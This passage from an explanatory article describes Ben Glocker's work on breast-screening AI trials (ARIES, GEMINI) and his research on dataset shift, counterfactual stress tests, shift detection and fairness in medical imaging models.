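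ARIES also suggested that Mia might help find more cancers as an extra reader. Mia flagged 41.2% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer, and 46.8% among women with dense breasts. A person reviewing a flagged mammogram might still have missed the cancer. The team used data from centres with both retrospective and live results to estimate that extra reading would find another 1.2 cancers per 1,000 cases. However, the records of interval cancers were probably incomplete for the later years.

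Company staff helped to test their own product. The authors' affiliations include Kheiron, DeepHealth, Imperial and four NHS screening services, and the last author is Kheiron's co-founder, Kecskemethy. ARIES is useful for comparing groups, which requires more cancer cases than most live studies can collect, but it cannot show how readers would behave when using Mia.

### GEMINI: Mia in a working clinic

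The GEMINI study, which Glocker did not co-author, is closer to what the task group asked for. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of Mia at the breast screening service in Aberdeen between February and October 2023. Every woman still had the standard double reading, which was done without seeing Mia's results. If the readers cleared a mammogram that Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers looked at it again with the suspicious areas outlined.

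The analysis covered 10,889 women. Routine reading found cancer in 106 of them. Mia flagged another 1,345 mammograms, and the senior readers recalled 55 of those women, of whom 11 had cancer. That is 10.4% more cancers, or one more per 1,000 women. The senior readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. More than half of the dismissals were because the mammogram showed no notable change from an earlier one. Mia did not compare a woman's new images with her old ones.

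The extra reading was live, but the team only simulated Mia as a second reader. Their main proposal combined extra reading with negatives-only second reading, at different thresholds:

| Use of Mia | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Negatives-only second reader (simulated) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together (part simulated) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

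The 31% saving assumes that one person reviews each extra flag. With two people it falls to 25%, and with three to 19%. The simulation also assumes that people would read just as well if they knew Mia was the second reader. A first reader might become more careless or more cautious, and GEMINI could not test that.

Seven of the 11 extra cancers that Mia helped doctors find were invasive. The other four were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread, though three of the four were high-grade. GEMINI does not yet show how much the women benefited, because the team does not have the three years of follow-up needed to see whether finding these cancers reduces interval cancers.

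A computer error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, but detection and recall rates were similar for women with and without the error. Mia could not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use, so the improvement would be smaller if averaged over everyone who attends screening.

The clinic also had to deal with dataset shift. An earlier study of 55,000 cases in the same region had found that Mia's performance varied with the mammography machines and their software, and that it needed local tuning, according to the University of Glasgow. The clinic therefore paused changes to its machines for GEMINI. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the start, but there was too little time and governance rules made it difficult, so the team used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia then flagged 14.6% of cases, up from 13.0% in the earlier study. De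 Vries and colleagues thought the increase could be due to chance or a software update on the machines.

Kheiron and DeepHealth staff also co-wrote the GEMINI paper, but researchers from the University of Aberdeen and the local NHS ran the analysis in a secure workspace that the company could not access. The company checked the reported results separately.

Eleven extra cancers in one region are limited evidence for a national programme. In November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening, which is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

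### HeartFlow and Definiens

From 2017 to 2019, Glocker advised Definiens, a company that made software for analysing images of tissue samples. He was a visiting researcher at his former employer, Microsoft Research Cambridge, from 2019 to 2021.

He has advised HeartFlow since 2018 and leads the HeartFlow-Imperial Research Team. HeartFlow is an American company that builds a 3D model of a patient's coronary arteries from a CT scan and estimates how much any narrowing restricts blood flow. An accurate estimate depends on segmenting the arteries well.

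Under the agreement, which Glocker and Daniel Rueckert led at Imperial, HeartFlow placed some of its staff at the university and paid for additional research posts. Glocker said the arrangement would let the researchers "go beyond publishing papers and turn our ideas into new clinical solutions", according to Imperial College London's *Personalised heart disease diagnosis gets a boost with new collaboration*. He later gave similar reasons for joining Kheiron. HeartFlow listed the first tasks as extracting artery models from CT scans taken over time, improving how scanners acquire and reconstruct images, and aligning images from different kinds of scanner, a problem Glocker had worked on since Munich.

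## What is Glocker working on now?

Glocker now works mainly on dataset shift. A model can pass every test and still fail on a new scanner or a different group of patients. One reason is what researchers call underspecification, when ordinary testing cannot separate a good model from a bad one. Two networks may score the same on scans from one hospital, the first because it recognises pneumonia and the second partly because it relies on a quirk of the local scanner. The difference shows up only on scans from elsewhere.

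Glocker holds a chair in "Safe Deployment of Medical Imaging AI" at Imperial, which Kheiron sponsors with the Royal Academy of Engineering. According to the Academy's *Research Chairs and Senior Research Fellowships 2022-23*, he is to develop safeguards that detect failures automatically, monitor performance and analyse bias. The work on detecting failures continues work from MIRA, his earlier European project.

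He also helps lead CHAI, the Causality in Healthcare AI Hub, which runs from February 2024 to January 2029, according to Imperial College London's *CHAI*. The University of Edinburgh leads the hub, and the UK's engineering research council is funding it with £12 million, according to the University of Manchester's *Universities secure £12 million boost for AI innovation*. Imperial and four other universities also take part. Sotirios Tsaftaris of Edinburgh is the director, and the CHAI Hub lists Glocker as Knowledge Transfer Lead in a leadership team of six. All six co-wrote *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, which is listed among the recent publications of VIOS, Tsaftaris's research group.

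Glocker's interest in causality goes back to *Causality Matters in Medical Imaging*, which he published with Daniel Castro and Ian Walker in *Nature Communications* in 2020. They argued that researchers should set out what causes what in their data before they train a model on it. A disease changes the tissue, the scanner affects how that tissue looks in the image, and a doctor's habits affect the label. Two hospitals can differ at any of these points, and the right remedy depends on where they differ.

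### Moving a mammogram to another scanner

The same year, Nick Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker introduced deep structural causal models, which use neural networks to answer "what if" questions about an image. In these models, an image x is the output of a function, x = f(u, c), where c is the list of recorded causes, such as the scanner, and u is everything else that made the image look as it does.

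Suppose a woman had a mammogram on scanner A, and a researcher wants to know how it would have looked on scanner B. The model takes three steps:

1. It infers what is specific to this image. Working backwards from the mammogram and the fact that it came from scanner A, it estimates u, which should capture things like the shape of the breast and the pattern of its tissue.
2. It changes one cause, replacing "scanner A" with "scanner B" and leaving u alone.
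3. It regenerates the image from the same u and the new scanner.

If scanner A adds 10 to the tissue's true value and scanner B multiplies it by 1.4, a pixel that reads 60 on scanner A has a true value of 50 and would read 70 on scanner B. Nobody knows the real functions, which involve whole images rather than single pixels, so the networks have to learn them from many scans.

It is hard to check the result, because the woman did not have the same mammogram on both machines. One known fault is that the software changes things it should have left alone. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, traced one cause of this in diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the usual software predicts the noise twice, once with the list of causes and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

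prediction = without + w · (with − without)

A weight w above 1 makes the requested change more visible, but it applies to every item on the list. A request to change a patient's recorded sex could therefore also exaggerate signs of disease. Xia, Glocker and their co-authors gave each group of attributes its own weight, so the software can strengthen only the group the user changed. This reduced unwanted changes in both everyday and medical images. The user still has to supply the causal graph, a diagram of which factors affect which.

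### Stress tests before a hospital uses the software

Developers can use counterfactual images to test a model before a hospital uses it on a new type of scanner. They convert their existing test scans to the new scanner's style and measure how much the model's performance drops. Older stress tests make the scans brighter, blurrier or higher in contrast. Developers often use similar alterations in training, so a model may pass these tests and still fail on a real new scanner.

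Stammel and colleagues compared the two kinds of test with how models actually behaved on new data. They trained models to detect pneumonia using PadChest, a collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, and to sort breasts into four density categories using EMBED, which has more than 290,000 mammograms. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, training each three times from different random starting points.

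The team trained the X-ray models on images from one make of scanner, or from patients of one recorded sex, and tested them on images from the other. They trained the mammography models on images from one type of scanner and tested them on images from three others. For each model, they measured the change in performance on real images from the new group, on counterfactual images of that group, and on images altered in five simple ways. They matched the real X-rays from the new group to the original ones for age and pneumonia, and the mammograms for breast density, so that a different mix of patients would not explain the result.

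The table shows how closely each test tracked the real change. A correlation of 1 means the predicted and real changes rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Change | Correlation, counterfactual test | Correlation, best simple test | Counterfactual test got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
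| X-ray scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The 0.93 correlation is less impressive than it looks. Performance fell when the X-ray models moved from one make of scanner to the other, and rose in the opposite direction, so a test can get a high correlation just by telling the two directions apart. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which measures whether two lists are in the same order, and for X-ray scanners it was only 0.49. With nine models in each direction, a test that always got the direction right but ranked the models at random would score about 0.53. The counterfactual images were therefore good for predicting which move would do harm, but there is little sign that they predicted which model's performance would fall most. For recorded sex, tau was higher, at 0.70.

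In mammography, the counterfactual test underestimated the drop. On the Senograph 2000D scanner, its average error was 0.031 on a scale where 1 is perfect performance, hardly better than the best simple test's 0.033. On the Clearview CSm scanner, its error was 0.003, compared with the best simple test's 0.013.

The method also needs a good deal of information in advance. The team assumed the causal graph, in which scanner and sex affect the image independently, and trained the image generator on scans from the target scanners. The generator did not need diagnoses for those scans, which helps because expert labels are expensive, but it could not have imitated a scanner absent from its training data. The sex results are harder to interpret, since images of men and women may differ for reasons other than anatomy, such as how staff took them. Radiologists have not yet judged whether the generated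 images are realistic.

A related framework, *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026), appeared in September and cites several of Glocker's papers. It generates versions of each scan that vary in factors that should not affect the diagnosis, then averages a classifier's predictions over them. This measures how stable and well calibrated the classifier is.

### Finding out what has changed

Once software is in use, the hospital needs to notice when the incoming scans change and find out why. In Aberdeen, for example, the cause of Mia's extra flags was unclear, and more cancer among the women would also have led to more flags.

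Recalibrating a model's scores is often enough when disease has become more common, but the same recalibration can make the model worse when the images look different. In 2023, Roschewitz, Glocker and several Kheiron colleagues published an automatic correction for scanner changes, but it fails when the real change is in how common the disease is.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a way to separate the two without any diagnoses for the new scans. It starts by comparing the new scans with a reference set from the data used to validate the model, in two ways. One test compares the model's output scores. The other compares features of the images themselves, which come from a network trained without labels. It uses a measure of distance that is, in words:

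distance² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same source, this is close to zero.

Both tests are necessary. With 250 mammography exams, comparing output scores caught only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the image comparisons caught at least 80%. But comparing output scores worked much better for detecting changes in disease frequency.

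If either test finds a difference, the software estimates how common the disease is in the new scans. For example, if 10% of the reference set has pneumonia and the estimate for the new scans is 20%, the software resamples the reference set to 20% and compares the image features again. If the difference has gone, the change was in disease frequency. If it remains, the images themselves look different, and the software checks the output scores again. If the scores differed before the resampling and match after it, both disease frequency and image appearance changed. Otherwise, the software attributes the whole difference to appearance.

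The team tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, drawing 200 random samples for each scenario. With 500 images, the software correctly identified changes in disease frequency 85% of the time, and changes of scanner or site 89% of the time (for mammography, with 250 exams). With 1,000 images, it correctly identified changes in disease frequency 95% of the time. When both had changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images, but only 75% to 79% in some of the X-ray and mammography tests.

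These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but the researchers created the changes by resampling public datasets, and changes in a real hospital may be messier. The false alarm rate was about 5% for most datasets, so a hospital that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year. The software also cannot distinguish changes caused by a new scanner from those caused by different patients, so someone would still have to investigate.

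### Disputes about fairness

The same reasoning led Glocker into a public disagreement. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied models trained on three collections of chest X-rays. The models wrongly labelled patients as having "no finding" more often in groups that health services have historically served badly. The charge is serious because a patient wrongly cleared by the software may get no treatment.

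In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied that the experiment could not establish underdiagnosis. The study had split each collection at random into training and test scans, so any mistakes in the labels were in both. If 100 patients in one group are ill and doctors missed 25 of them, a model that has learned to miss the same 25 looks perfect because it agrees with the labels, while a model that correctly finds them is marked wrong 25 times.

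Bernhardt and colleagues offered other explanations for the gap. In one collection, depending on ethnic group, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A single decision threshold would then produce different error rates even if the model performed equally well on everyone's scans. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, which added further errors.

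They did not suggest that the models were fair, and by their argument a company could not use such data to prove its product fair either. Glocker declared part-time jobs and stock options at HeartFlow and Kheiron. A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), also criticised the study, and a published reply answered both. Glocker has reported gaps between groups himself. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, his team found that models detected fluid around the lungs 10.7% to 11.6% less well in Black patients than on average across groups.

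His later work with Charles Jones, a PhD student, asks when bias in the data does most damage. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, start from an identity:

p(disease | image) = Σ_a p(disease | image, group a) · p(group a | image)

The last term is how easily the model can predict a patient's group from the image. If the prediction is easy, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including a bad rule for a group with bad labels. Otherwise it applies the same blend of rules to everyone, and the correct labels in one group help to protect the other. Jones and Glocker measured this with a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for predicting sex was 0.64 from retinal photographs and about 0.98 from chest X-rays.

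They then relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy and retrained the models. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the group was hard to identify, with a score below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall more the easier the group was to identify.

One obvious response is to stop the model from using group information at all. This is fair representation learning, which trains a network to discard anything that would reveal the group. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that it cannot help accuracy when the test data come from the same source as the training data. The argument has three parts:

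- Discarding group information achieves something only if an ordinary model would have used it. An ordinary model uses it only if it helps to predict the labels in the training data, beyond what the signs of disease already reveal.
- Discarding it is harmless only if it does not help to predict the labels in the test data.
- If both sets of data come from the same source, these two conditions contradict each other.

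The proof assumes that an ordinary model learns everything useful in the training data and ignores the rest, which real networks do only approximately. Jones and colleagues therefore also did 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. When training and test data came from the same source, discarding group information made no difference or reduced accuracy. They then added bias to the training data and tested on unaltered data. Discarding group information now helped the disadvantaged group, but only when the bias affected how the disease looked in the images and the group was easy to identify. When groups were hard to identify, it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups.

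Much of the disagreement in this field is about what fairness means. Some researchers want software to give positive results at equal rates across groups. Jones and colleagues don't call this goal illegitimate, but they point out that developers often achieve equality by making results worse for some groups or for everyone, which is hard to accept in diagnosis. Jones and Glocker instead define the fairest model as the one that would perform best if the data were free of unfair influences.

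Someone then has to decide which influences are unfair. A disease may be more common in one group for biological reasons, which a model should use, or because the group has had poor access to care, which the model perhaps should not use. Researchers cannot settle this from the images alone. Every method for measuring or removing bias depends on assumptions about causes, and some of those assumptions are ethical. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem.

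Their own approach is hard to test for the same reason. A proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, but a team with unbiased data could simply train on it. Jones and colleagues suggest that the field may need standard research protocols and reporting rules, like those for clinical trials.
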